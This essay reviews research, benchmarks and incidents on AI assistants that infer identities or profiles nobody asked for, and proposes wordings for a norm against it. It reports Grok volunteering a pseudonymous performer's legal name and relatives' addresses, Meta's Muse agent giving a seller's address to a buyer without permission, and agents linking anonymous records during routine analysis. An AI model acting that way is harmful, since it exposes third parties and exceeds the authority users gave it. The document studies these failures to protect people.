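| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to target ads | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
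| Outside apps, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the ratings don't show whether participants objected to the recipient or the purpose. About half of them also found the idea of an outside app acting for them too abstract to tell apart from advertising.

The study gives the skeptics only limited support. Its eighteen participants, most of them young and very familiar with AI, can't represent users in general. They had also agreed to look at a list of inferences about themselves, and the same inferences might be less welcome in the middle of an unrelated task. Some of their objections also resemble the standing norm. Participants saw little use in the system having 23 of the 166 inferences they rated accurate, and nine people objected to inferences as unnecessary.

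The larger gap is that the researchers asked users only about inferences concerning themselves. Users can't speak for a roommate or the warehouse supervisor. Users themselves gave the lowest ratings to inferences about relationships, which often involve someone else.

### Attackers who ask for every step

Skeptics argue that even if absent people do mind, a norm in the model won't protect them from anyone determined to identify them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) show what such a person can now do in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They summarized the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, leaving out names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web access then tried to identify each user. It correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between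 $1 and $4.

The researchers also tested genuinely anonymous material, a set of partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published about how scientists use AI. They ran the agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The agent named 11 of them. After checking by hand, the researchers judged nine of the names correct, though they could not be certain.

The larger tests required accounts with known owners, so they used more people with public LinkedIn links and also split individual Reddit users' histories in two. The table shows the share of people the method matched correctly when it was set so that 99% of the matches it reported were right. The older method is adapted from Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix attack.

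| Matching task | Candidates | AI method | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 | About a third | Close to 0% |
| Posts in different Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

These rates may overstate the danger to people who try hard to stay anonymous. Some tests used people who had linked their forum accounts to LinkedIn, and others split one account in two, which produces halves that are more alike than two separate accounts. The correct match was also always among the candidates. When the researchers tested a simpler version of the method with only one person in 10,000 having a match to find, it still found about 9% of those matches, and 90% of the matches it reported were correct.

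Lermen and colleagues suggest that AI companies could monitor for misuse and train models to refuse, but they are pessimistic about blocking attacks that identify people. Their method consists of summarizing, searching and ranking, which are also common in legitimate work. A model that receives only one of these steps may be unable to recognize its purpose.

That is a serious objection to relying on refusals, but it has little bearing on the standing norm, because an attacker has requested every step. The norm is meant to prevent accidents like the HR analyst's, and her assistant has material that an outside attacker usually lacks, such as staff lists and survey answers. If such accidents are rare, which is an empirical question, skeptics can reply that a rule against them is not worth the trouble.

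### Protecting people by other means

Publishing less linkable data would help prevent both deliberate and accidental identification. If the company had given the analyst only group totals from the survey, no assistant could have picked out the supervisor's answer. People are also harder to identify when they reveal less. In the film forums, Lermen and colleagues' method found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of reported matches correct. The researchers recommend that platforms restrict bulk downloads and detect automated scraping.

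Removing the obvious identifiers is not enough, however. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the donated ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people. They deleted the messages in which users stated demographic details and asked a model to infer age, gender and country from the rest. The model still inferred these details correctly for users who fitted its default assumptions, but it misdescribed those who did not. More thorough editing might prevent this, but it would also remove much of what makes such text worth reading. An analyst given only group totals would not see a specific complaint about management.

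Platforms could also give users more control over inferences. Monteiro and colleagues propose letting users accept or reject an inference when the system makes it, later correct it or let it expire, and approve each outside party that receives it. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) suggests that assistants explain why they are speaking up at that moment and work within an "interruption budget".

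Shaikh and colleagues tried to block observations that the user would not expect the system to record, using a filter based on contextual integrity. Participants still flagged seven of 180 statements as violations of their privacy. One was surprised to see friends named, and another found that the system had turned a phishing email into a confident statement about their interests. In the Gumbo trial, the filter let the system save inferences on sensitive subjects because a participant had discussed those subjects with other people, but the participant wanted a stricter standard than their own behavior implied. The filter also gives the friends no say in what the system records about them.

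Users most clearly support limits on who receives their information, since whether the recipient was the AI company or an outsider had the largest effect on Monteiro and colleagues' access ratings. Shaikh and colleagues recommend keeping a general user model on the user's own computer or private servers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that health profiles could stay on the device or expire, because a profile that makes advice safer could also be used for surveillance.

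Such limits could keep an advertiser from learning that the colleague in the mailbox example is probably pregnant, but they would not stop the assistant from telling the mailbox's owner, the person she may least want to find out. Better publishing practices would not help her either, because nobody published her calendar gaps or the pharmacy receipt.

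## Do assistants identify people without being asked?

Most research on AI and re-identification can't show how often accidents like the HR analyst's happen, because the researchers tell the model to identify someone. The main exception is InferLink, a benchmark Ko and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. A third of its requests are only for ordinary analysis.

### Two tables with one person in common

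Each InferLink case consists of two invented tables of ten records each. One holds identified records, such as customers and their purchases, and the other holds anonymous ones, such as product reviews. Exactly one person appears in both tables.

A record contains nine details, five of which appear in both tables. Three of these shared details are broad, such as the kind of product someone buys, and make the tables comparable. The other two are rarer, such as an unusual number of refunds, and quickly narrow down who the person could be. An agent finds the person by noticing that a row in one table matches a row in the other on all five shared details (the quasi-identifiers). There are 100 ways to pair a row from each table, so a random guess would be right 1% of the time.

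Ko and colleagues varied what the shared details were about:

- lasting traits, such as tastes and refund habits;
- times and places, such as when someone starts work and which restricted areas they enter;
- a mixture of the two.

They made 20 pairs of tables for each kind of cue and used every pair with three requests, for a total of 180 cases: an ordinary analysis (such as whether reviewers spend more), a search for anyone in both tables, and a search for a named person. Because all three requests use the same tables, differences in their results can't come from some tables being easier to match.

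The researchers tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, each set up as an agent that could open files and run code. In a short scripted conversation, they gave each agent the task and then the tables. An agent succeeded at linkage if it identified the right person at any point in the conversation.

### Linkage with and without a request

| Request | Kind of cue | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
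|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | Lasting traits | 45% | 15% | 80% |
| Ordinary analysis | Times and places | 25% | 25% | 70% |
| Ordinary analysis | Mixture | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Ordinary analysis | Average | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | Average | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a named person | Average | 72% | 85% | 98% |

When the user asked only for an analysis, Claude 4.5 still identified the person in 46 of 60 cases, and GPT-5 did so in 8. Claude's true rate on such cases is probably between 65% and 86%, and GPT-5's between 7% and 24%, so chance can't explain the gap. The differences between kinds of cue are much less certain, because each figure comes from only 20 cases. A model that identified people 10% of the time would still identify nobody in about one of every eight sets of 20 cases.

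A model may fail to identify someone because it never looked for a match or because it looked and missed it. Its success rate when asked to find anyone who appears in both tables is a rough measure of its ability. GPT-5 succeeded in 85% of cases when asked but only 13% when not asked, so without a request it made about 15% of the matches it was capable of. The same calculation gives 84% for Claude 4.5 and about 80% for o4-mini, though the o4-mini figure is somewhat uncertain because Ko and colleagues report two different rates for one group of its cases. o4-mini therefore seems almost as ready as Claude to link records, but worse at it. GPT-5 and Claude had similar ability but behaved very differently, which suggests that a model can be good at matching people without doing it at every opportunity.

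None of the three models refused anything during ordinary analysis, so GPT-5's restraint there did not take the form of refusals. Refusals seem to have depended on how suspicious the request looked. When the cues were times and places, GPT-5 never refused a request to find anyone who appeared in both tables, but it refused a quarter of the time when the user also named a target, and its success rate fell from 90% to 65%. Ko and colleagues suspect that a name combined with locations and times resembles surveillance, which safety training teaches models to avoid. The HR analyst's question about turnover contains nothing that resembles surveillance, so training a model to spot suspicious requests would probably not have protected the supervisor.

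### Was the linkage part of the job?

Ko and colleagues describe the linkage during ordinary analysis as a by-product of helpfulness. But an inference counts as unrequested only if the task doesn't need it, and their benchmark's design makes that hard to judge. They discarded any scenario in which one table would have been enough, and required each task to combine details found only in the first table with details found only in the second. If spending is in one file and reviewing is in another, the obvious way to relate them is to match the people, so an agent that does this may only be doing what the task requires.

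However, the match was of little use for the analysis. Only one person appears in both tables, and one customer is not enough to tell whether reviewers spend more. Comparing groups of customers would be more useful and needs no linkage. The agent might have to look for matches to discover that there was only one, but it could usefully tell the user that without saying who the person was.

GPT-5's results also suggest that the agents could usually finish without identifying anyone. It averaged 0.87 out of 1 for completing the ordinary tasks, and with mixed cues it scored 0.82 and identified no one. Claude 4.5 identified the most people and scored highest, at 0.97, but o4-mini identified three times as many as GPT-5 and scored only 0.82. Claude also completed most of the tasks when Ko and colleagues instructed it not to link records. But these scores reflect only whether the agent completed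 the task, so the analyses that involved linkage may have been better.

Another problem is that the benchmark counts an identification at any point in the conversation. One agent might merge the tables, mention the matching row while checking its work, and then write a report about spending that refers to no individual. Another might write in its report that customer CUST-2847 wrote certain anonymous reviews. Both could count as successful linkage, although only the second agent's report identifies anyone. An agent that noticed the match and said nothing would count as not having linked the records. GPT-5's low rate may therefore reflect matches it noticed but chose not to mention, which is what defenders of the disclosure-only position want.

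The scripts may also have encouraged identification. Ko and colleagues write that each conversation "elicits an identity hypothesis" under the request in question. If the ordinary-analysis scripts did this too, perhaps by asking about notable individuals, the user came closer to asking for a name than the label "ordinary analysis" suggests.

It is unclear whether the rates would be higher or lower with real data. InferLink always contains a match and has no near-duplicates, such as two supervisors from the same district, though the researchers leave these to future work. In a real company, an agent would face more doubtful matches. It might not mention them, or it might name the wrong person, an error that InferLink's linkage rate does not measure. But real data may also offer more opportunities to identify people. In the survey case, everyone who answered is on the staff list, so an assistant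 that compared the files could find dozens of possible matches.

All three models also date from 2025, and InferLink appears to be the only public benchmark that varies the request in this way. Newer models are probably better at matching records, but the contrast between GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 shows that ability doesn't reliably predict what a model does unasked. The closest evidence from newer models is Huang and colleagues' finding that GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes mentioned a user's sensitive attribute in a routine message that didn't need it. In that study, however, the assistant was revealing something about a user it already knew, and its memory sometimes stated the attribute outright.

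### A test that could separate the two

A better experiment would give an agent the same two tables and a task that requires reading both but gives no reason to combine them. For example, the user could ask for total spending by product category from the purchase file and the average rating by category from the review file. The agent could complete this control task without identifying anyone. A task that used only one file would be a weaker control, because an agent that never opened the other file could not link them.

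For comparison, another group of agents could receive a task that does require matching, such as removing customers counted twice. If Claude 4.5 identified people in 70% of the control cases, most of its 77% in InferLink would look like habit, and there would be a lot for the standing norm to prevent. If the control rate were 5%, most of the InferLink figure would look like a reasonable attempt to do the job. Sixty cases per condition would easily distinguish those two results. Distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 10% would take more than 400 cases per condition by the usual statistical standards.

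The researchers should also record separately whether an agent made a match while working, saved it in a file or put it in the final answer, since the standing norm and the disclosure-only position treat these differently. Some pairs of tables should have nobody in common, so that any match between them would be false.

### Profiles built from browsing and chats

Studies of products already in use provide better evidence of profiling than of identification. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) audited the ten most popular AI browser assistants, which are extensions that answer questions and summarize pages while someone browses. The researchers revealed a user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests to each assistant. They then tested with prompts whether the assistant had built a profile of the user and used it to tailor its answers.

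In the tests based on web searches, four of the ten products (ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider) profiled the user on all five attributes and used what they had learned outside the context where the clues had appeared. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of profiling, and Harpa tailored its answers only within the same context. The products differed widely even though they do similar work, as did the models in InferLink.

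All but one of the assistants generated their responses on remote servers, and several sent page contents there, in some cases the full page. One, Merlin, also collected what users typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a tax agency's site. An assistant may therefore hold far more facts about someone than that person has knowingly told it, although collecting facts is not the same as inferring them.

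The audit shows that some assistants draw and use conclusions about users who never asked to be profiled. It doesn't show assistants volunteering those conclusions, since the researchers had to probe for them. Some of the attributes may have come from a single search or page rather than from aggregation. The person profiled was always the user, who might welcome some of the tailoring.

Chatbot memories leave a clearer record, because users can obtain copies of them. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, used their GDPR right of access to request their ChatGPT data and then donated it. ChatGPT had saved memories for 65 of them, 2,050 in total. The researchers searched the messages that had triggered these entries for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and found an explicit instruction behind only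 84 entries, or 4%. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without one, though the true share is probably a little lower, because a keyword search can miss instructions phrased differently.

GPT-4o classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data under the GDPR, and 7% as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health. More than half of the entries described the user's state of mind, mainly desires. One described a fear of failure in major career decisions. The classification was only moderately reliable, since the researchers' own labels for personal data agreed with the model's 73% of the time. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, but OpenAI trains it not to save sensitive ones on its own initiative.

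Most of these memories repeat what users had said. GPT-4o, used again to check the entries against each user's history, rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Almost one entry in four therefore went beyond the user's words, many of them only slightly. One person asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, and ChatGPT saved that he wanted to improve his energy by changing his diet. Another asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana.

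These ratings may understate how often ChatGPT had guessed. The history used in the check included earlier memories, so a guess once saved as a fact could later count as support for another memory. On the other hand, GPT-4o sometimes gave a low rating because it had no access to a file the user had uploaded.

Dash and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence that ChatGPT stored information about users without being asked, and weaker evidence that it inferred much about them. Both examples need only one message, so neither shows ChatGPT combining information from several. The study also examined what the entries revealed about the users, and in none of its examples does ChatGPT identify an anonymous person by name.

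### Names and addresses nobody asked for

Several reported incidents come close to this. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443* reports that in February 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok publicly gave the legal name and birthdate of Siri Dahl, an adult performer who works under a pseudonym, without being asked. Dahl said she had worked to keep both private. Impersonation accounts and stolen content under her legal name reportedly appeared afterwards. 404 Media, which reported the story, also stressed in a segment title of its podcast episode *Ring Is Just Getting Started* that nobody had asked.

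This is the clearest public example of an assistant volunteering the identity of someone who was using a pseudonym. It's unclear from the database entry how Grok obtained the name. Grok may have found both names on a single web page and repeated a fact it should have left out, or it may have connected them using several sources, which would be an unrequested aggregation inference. A rule limited to aggregation inferences would cover only the second possibility, though the harm to Dahl would be the same.

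Grok had already shown a tendency to add personal details. In December 2025, journalists at the technology site Futurism gave it the names of 33 people who were not public figures, with little more than the word "address". Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* that ten of the searches immediately produced a correct current home address. Seven more produced an old one, and Grok flatly declined only once. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests.

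The journalists had asked for home addresses, but Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses, and lists of relatives with their addresses. It seemed to compile these by cross-referencing commercial databases with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. The relatives were data subjects whom nobody had mentioned, and Grok could have given the requested address without revealing anything about them. The added details were an unrequested profile, even though the original request was intrusive. They are weaker evidence of what Grok would do during a task like the HR analyst's.

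Another Grok case shows how hard it can be to tell what a user has asked for. Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, posted a photo of his vandalized front lawn. The photo showed a walrus-shaped mailbox and some landscaping but no address. Futurism reports that a user who liked the mailbox asked Grok "where is this at??" and that Grok replied with what appeared to be Portnoy's exact home address. The user had asked for a location, but "Florida" or the name of a town would have answered such a casual question.

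In September 2026, an assistant disclosed a user's home address, which it had not needed to infer. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, had let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse agreed on a deal, gave the buyer Robb's address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, told him that Robb was there. Robb knew about none of this. According to *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), he had entered the address as the pickup location but had not given Muse permission to share it with buyers.

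Muse got the address from Robb, so the standing norm would not have helped him. A disclosure rule that required Muse to check with him before sending the address might have. Meta's David Singleton said the company had looked into other complaints of this kind and found that Muse had followed users' direct instructions, according to IT之家's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), a Chinese news report on the case. Users and companies may therefore disagree about whether an assistant acted without being asked, especially when a user has given it broad permission to handle a task.

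Other disclosures are plain mistakes. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that strangers contacted a Spanish engineer at least eight times in three months because the chatbots had given out his private number as that of pharmacies and other businesses. Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, a Slovene reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that a Reddit user got calls for about a month from people looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith, apparently because Google's AI had given them the user's number. Neither account suggests that the chatbot had worked out who the person was.

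None of these incidents closely matches the survey case, in which an assistant links two files during ordinary work and names someone. But incidents like that would rarely become public. Grok revealed Dahl's name on a social network where anyone could read it, and Robb found out what Muse had done because a buyer came to his home. Only the analyst would see the remark about the warehouse supervisor. Even if it damaged his career, the supervisor would probably never learn that an assistant had made it, and the analyst would have little reason to report it.

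## How could the norm be worded?

If an assistant names the warehouse supervisor, hardly anyone outside his company will hear of it, so developers can't rely on complaints to reveal a missing rule and would have to write one in advance. A natural starting point is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The version OpenAI published on October 29, 2026 and the one from October 2025 both contain something close to the standing norm.

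### What OpenAI's rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibited the model from responding to requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information was somewhere online. This was a "root" rule, so neither users nor the companies building products on the model could switch it off. One example shows that the rule covered compiling information as well as revealing single facts. A user asks for the email addresses, home addresses and Social Security numbers of everyone who works at a company. OpenAI marked as a violation a reply in which the assistant plans to guess each email address from the person's name, send test messages to see which ones bounce, and look up homes on a property map. These are aggregation inferences, but the user asked for them. The rule applied only to requests, so it did not cover the case of the HR analyst, who never asked for a name.

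Another passage allowed the assistant to translate, summarize, classify or reformat material that users supplied, even if it contained private information. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and gets back a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasoned that people who already have some content gain little from having it in another form. But it told the model to output only material drawn from the user's input, and not to "create or infer missing parts" of disallowed content.

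On a generous reading, that covers the survey, because an anonymous answer is missing its author's name. But the limit applied to content the model would otherwise have to withhold, and a complaint about management hardly qualifies. The name isn't really missing from the upload either, since it is in the staff list. The remark about the supervisor therefore arguably uses only the user's own material. OpenAI's reason for allowing such work is also weak here, because the analyst had both files but not the match, which is the part that could harm him.

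The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec comes closer. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, quotes a new section on how the model should use context, meaning earlier conversations, memories, files and tool results. The model should not use or mention context "merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against risks such as outdated information, misreadings and the wrong audience, and should distinguish what the user said from what it concluded. OpenAI also invokes contextual integrity. If a user told the model that she was pregnant, a message it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this.

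An assistant that followed the advice about available context would probably leave the supervisor out. But the pregnancy example is about sharing the user's own information with outsiders, whereas in the survey case the user would receive information about an outsider who needs protection. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also wants the model to consider the circumstances of everyone its work affects. That includes the supervisor, though it doesn't settle whether the assistant may name him. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach the model little about difficult cases. That complaint seems fair to me in the case of the pregnant user's email, since hardly anyone would defend announcing her news.

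Usage policies don't cover this case, because they govern what customers may do with a product. A ban on profiling in such a policy binds the person using the assistant, and the analyst, who only asked why staff leave, has profiled nobody.

Developers who want a particular result will have to specify it, though a skeptic might argue that models' own judgment is enough. In Ko and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.5 identified people far more often than GPT-5 did during the same ordinary analyses. Any wording will still rely heavily on judgment, and in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to exercise good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. Even an explicit rule won't be enough, since OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five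 core values*.

### Whose expectations count

Kerr asked what standard judges should use when applying the mosaic theory, how they should group facts, what would justify a search and what the remedy should be. Anyone drafting a norm for assistants faces a version of each question.

A standard based on what the user expects would not protect the supervisor if the analyst were delighted to learn who wrote the bitter answer. A standard based on what the data subject expects would protect him, since he would certainly object, but it would also protect a fraudster whose two false identities an insurer is trying to connect.

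Professional practice handles both cases better, because conscientious survey researchers don't unmask respondents and fraud examiners who are equally careful do match claims. OpenAI has made it a default for its models to follow relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America. But much of what people ask of assistants, such as sorting a shopping list, belongs to no profession, and the assistant then has little to go on except the request. A workable standard is therefore what the user's task needs. Where a relevant profession exists, its practice can guide the assistant in judging those needs.

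### Which facts count together

Kerr raises puzzles about how to group periods of tracking. The equivalent question for assistants is whether to count the facts in one file, one conversation, months of memory or the work of several agents.

A single conversation is a convenient unit for a chatbot, but less so for newer products. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across whatever apps the user connects. An agent that looks after someone's mailbox for a year may never start a new conversation in any useful sense. Conversely, one task may be split among several agents. One might summarize the survey, another the staff list, and a third might combine the summaries without opening either file. Mowshowitz notes that under the new Spec, the model must not get around restrictions through delegation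 or indirect action, which suggests treating the three agents as one.

The model may also be unable to tell reliably how many facts a conclusion rests on, because it may have lost some of them and kept only a note of what they implied. In 2025 OpenAI warned that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations, so the model may not see everything the user has said.

A norm about the conclusion is easier to apply than one about the facts behind it. "The supervisor wrote this answer" identifies someone whether the facts came from one file or from four agents. The Supreme Court did something similar in *Chatrie* when it stopped counting hours of location data.

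Drafters would still have to say how narrow a conclusion must be before it identifies someone. Describing a person as "one of the two supervisors on the night shift" could do nearly as much damage as naming them. If a company already withholds survey results for teams of fewer than five, the assistant could use the same minimum.

### What justifies an exception

The obvious exception to the norm is danger. In 2025, OpenAI gave its models a root rule that they should try to prevent imminent real-world harm without being asked. In its video-call examples, the assistant should speak up if the camera shows the user working under scaffolding that looks ready to fall, but if the user walks away from a pan on a lit stove, it should stay quiet until black smoke appears.

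"Imminent" is too strict a test for inferences. The user who takes carbamazepine, the epilepsy drug that can make the contraceptive pill fail, is in no immediate danger, but if the assistant waits until she is, she could become pregnant before it speaks. A better test is whether someone is likely to come to serious harm that they could avoid if the assistant spoke now.

The exception belongs inside the norm, not in a separate rule. Under the 2025 Spec, the model was supposed to do nothing when two root principles conflicted. If a developer followed that approach and made both the norm and the danger rule root principles, the model wouldn't warn the user when the two conflicted.

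An exception should also permit no more than the danger requires. Suppose one of the anonymous survey answers suggests that its author is thinking of suicide. Naming the likely author might bring help the same day. But the match could be wrong, and a manager would then approach the wrong person and perhaps stop looking. If it is right, the employer learns something very private about an employee who had chosen not to sign. The assistant could instead tell the analyst immediately that one answer suggests a risk to somebody's life, and propose that the company send everyone the details of a crisis line and a confidential contact. If the analyst then asks who wrote it, the assistant has a request with an obvious reason. Some people would want the assistant to give the name straight away, and I don't think that's unreasonable. However, a general exception for danger would let an assistant identify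 people based only on its own reading of a few unhappy sentences.

A user's legitimate interest is a poor basis for an exception. A company has good reason to want to know if a supplier's director shares an address with the employee who chose the supplier. But employers have some interest in almost everything about their staff, so the exception would leave the norm with little effect.

### What to do on noticing a match

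An assistant can't reliably decide not to notice something. When two files share columns, it may notice a matching row without looking for one. A norm against forming the inference may therefore require something the assistant can't do. It would be better to regulate the other three acts: looking for confirmation, storing the conclusion, and stating it or acting on it.

Silence is the simplest response to a match, but the analyst might ask whether any of the answers can be traced. According to KIberblick, OpenAI expects the model to answer questions about its use of context fully and correctly. Answering "no" would be a lie, and volunteering the supervisor's name would defeat the norm's purpose. The assistant can truthfully reply that someone could trace certain answers by comparing jobs and districts. If the analyst then asks for names, the rules about requests apply.

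Alternatively, the assistant could warn the analyst that some answers may not be anonymous, because both files list job and district, and offer to remove those columns. A careful analyst would be grateful for the warning, but it would also show a vindictive manager how to work out who gave which answers.

Two precautions reduce that risk. The assistant can base the warning on visible features of the files, such as shared columns and very small teams, and give it whether or not it has matched anyone, so that the warning doesn't reveal that a match exists. It can also offer the remedy in the same message, so that the user's easiest next step is to accept it. With those precautions, a warning seems right for the analyst, who is best placed to fix the files before they go any further. It is less suitable when the user has shown hostility toward the people who answered.

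### Three wordings

In the drafts below, to "use" a conclusion means to look for confirmation of it, store it, state it or act on it.

- **Amount threshold:** Do not use a conclusion about a person that rests on more than three facts.
- **Protected list:** Do not use an inferred conclusion about anyone's identity, home address, health or sexuality.
- **Necessity test:** Do not use an inferred conclusion that identifies or profiles a person, unless the user asked for it or the task cannot be done adequately without it.

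Six invented cases show how the wordings differ. In the first, the turnover survey, the supervisor's job and district are enough to identify him. In the second, an insurer's investigator asks which claims under different names come from the same person, and the best matches share a phone number, a bank account, a repair garage and a doctor. In the third, a user asks the assistant to tighten the prose in an unsigned essay by a midwife at the only hospital on a small island, and the assistant can tell who wrote it. In the fourth, a user wants her shopping list sorted by aisle, and it includes folic acid, ginger sweets and maternity tights. In the fifth, the user who takes carbamazepine and the pill asks for a packing list. In the sixth, a user wants to brighten a photo before posting it publicly, and a street sign and house number are legible in the background.

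| Case | What the assistant should do | Amount threshold | Protected list | Necessity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover survey | Explain turnover and name nobody | Fails: two facts identify him | Works | Works |
| Fraud review | Match the claims | Fails: blocks the best matches | Fails: blocks every match | Works |
| Anonymous essay | Edit it, name nobody, point out revealing details | Fails: allows the name | Fails: stops the name but also the warning | Fails: stops the name but also the warning |
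| Shopping list | Sort it without comment | Fails: allows a remark about pregnancy | Works | Works |
| Drug interaction | Warn the user | Works | Fails: blocks the warning | Fails: blocks the warning |
| Photo | Brighten it and offer to blur the address | Fails: allows the address in a caption | Fails: stops the caption but also the offer | Fails: stops the caption but also the offer |

These verdicts assume the model follows each draft literally. A sensible model would probably warn about the photo whatever the draft said, but a draft is badly worded if it works only when the model ignores it.

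#### The amount threshold

The threshold gives the right result in one case, and only because the drug interaction happens to involve two facts. How much facts reveal depends little on how many there are. The supervisor's two details identify him within his company but would fit many people in a large city. It is also unclear how to count facts, since "a night-shift supervisor from the northern district" could be one or three.

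In the fraud review, the threshold would allow the assistant to give the investigator a match based on two shared details, which could easily be a coincidence, but not a more reliable match based on six.

A better threshold would be based on the number of people a record could describe. The norm could, for example, bar any conclusion that narrows an anonymous record to fewer than five people. That would protect the supervisor and the midwife. But the assistant would have to estimate how many people fit, and even Zheng and colleagues' method for this can be off by a factor of five, so an estimate of five could mean one person or 25. This threshold would also still block the fraud review, and it would do nothing about the shopping list, because the assistant already knows whose list it is.

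#### The protected list

The list is much easier to apply, because the assistant only has to recognize what kind of conclusion it has reached. It protects the supervisor and the pregnant user without any calculation. Its main fault is that it applies regardless of why the user came. The assistant can't help the fraud investigator, and it can't warn the user on carbamazepine because the warning concerns her health.

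No list will be complete, either. An assistant could infer from calendar gaps, an updated CV and a call with a recruiter that a named colleague is about to resign. That could cost the colleague a bonus, but the list doesn't cover it. The list also omits religion, immigration status, debts and union membership. Adding them would protect more people, but each addition would create more cases like the fraud review, in which a user needs an inference that the list forbids. Charities, for example, work out who is in debt so that they can help them.

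#### The necessity test

Only the necessity test distinguishes the survey from the fraud review, although the assistant does much the same thing in both, comparing rows in two sets of records. Its three failures all come from silence when the user would want to know something. Two additions repair them:

> If you infer something that identifies or profiles a person, do not try to confirm it, store it, state it or act on it unless the user asked for it, the task cannot be done adequately without it, or someone is likely to come to serious harm and speaking now could prevent it. In an emergency, reveal no more than the danger requires. If the material could expose someone, you may say so and offer a remedy, but do not name the person or state what you have inferred.

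This wording lets the assistant tell the user about her drugs, suggest that the essay's author leave out the island, and offer to blur the house number.

The word "adequately" still needs care, because an assistant could choose a method that involves matching individuals and then count the match as necessary. The norm should also require a method that identifies nobody if one would do the job about as well.

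"Asked" is another loose word. People often give an assistant two files and ask for anything interesting. If that counted as a request for the supervisor's name, the norm would not apply whenever a user was vague. A drafter could specify that a general invitation is not a request to identify anyone, and that the user has to ask for an identity in terms a bystander would recognize. The assistant can always ask whether the user wants results about individuals or only about groups, since that is a question about the work and doesn't imply bad motives.

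The list is still useful as a supplement. When it is unclear whether a task needs a conclusion, the assistant could treat conclusions about health, sexuality, home addresses and who wrote anonymous material as unneeded until the user says otherwise. This would give the assistant a clear rule for doubtful cases without blocking the investigator's work.

A developer could also describe a character instead of writing rules of this kind. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec, which he sees as principles and rules of action, with the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. In the constitution's style, the norm might be to have the discretion of a good colleague. This would probably give the right answer in all six cases, including the warnings that the literal drafts block. It gives less help with the supply contract, since one good colleague would mention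 the shared address and another would think it none of their business. The supervisor, or anyone else, would also find it hard to tell from such a sentence what to expect.

### Would a changeable default repair the failures?

Constantin reports that most rules in the new Spec are defaults that users and developers (the companies that build products on the model, often called operators) can change. OpenAI distinguishes two strengths of default. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, but context can override a guideline. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

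Letting people change the wording helps when it is too strict for the person who can change it. An insurer building a fraud tool could take identity off the protected list or raise the threshold to 20 facts, so that its investigator could do her job. The drug interaction case is harder, because a user who took health off the list would also allow the assistant to remark on her pregnancy while sorting her shopping. And the user who most needs the warning doesn't know there is anything to be warned about, so she has no reason to change the setting.

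Being able to change the default doesn't help when a wording is too lax, because the person left unprotected has no access to the settings. The supervisor can't lower the threshold in his employer's software, and the midwife can't lower it in the account of whoever is editing her essay. A changeable default therefore fixes the protected list's problem in the fraud review and part of its problem in the drug case, but it doesn't fix the threshold's failures in the survey and essay cases.

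Being able to override the necessity test matters less, because asking for an inference already lifts it, but an override would allow standing instructions. For example, a company could tell its contract-review assistant to check every supplier for conflicts of interest. Noticing the shared address would then be part of the task, and the company could tell its purchasing staff that it runs such checks. That seems better than leaving an assistant to decide which coincidences to mention.

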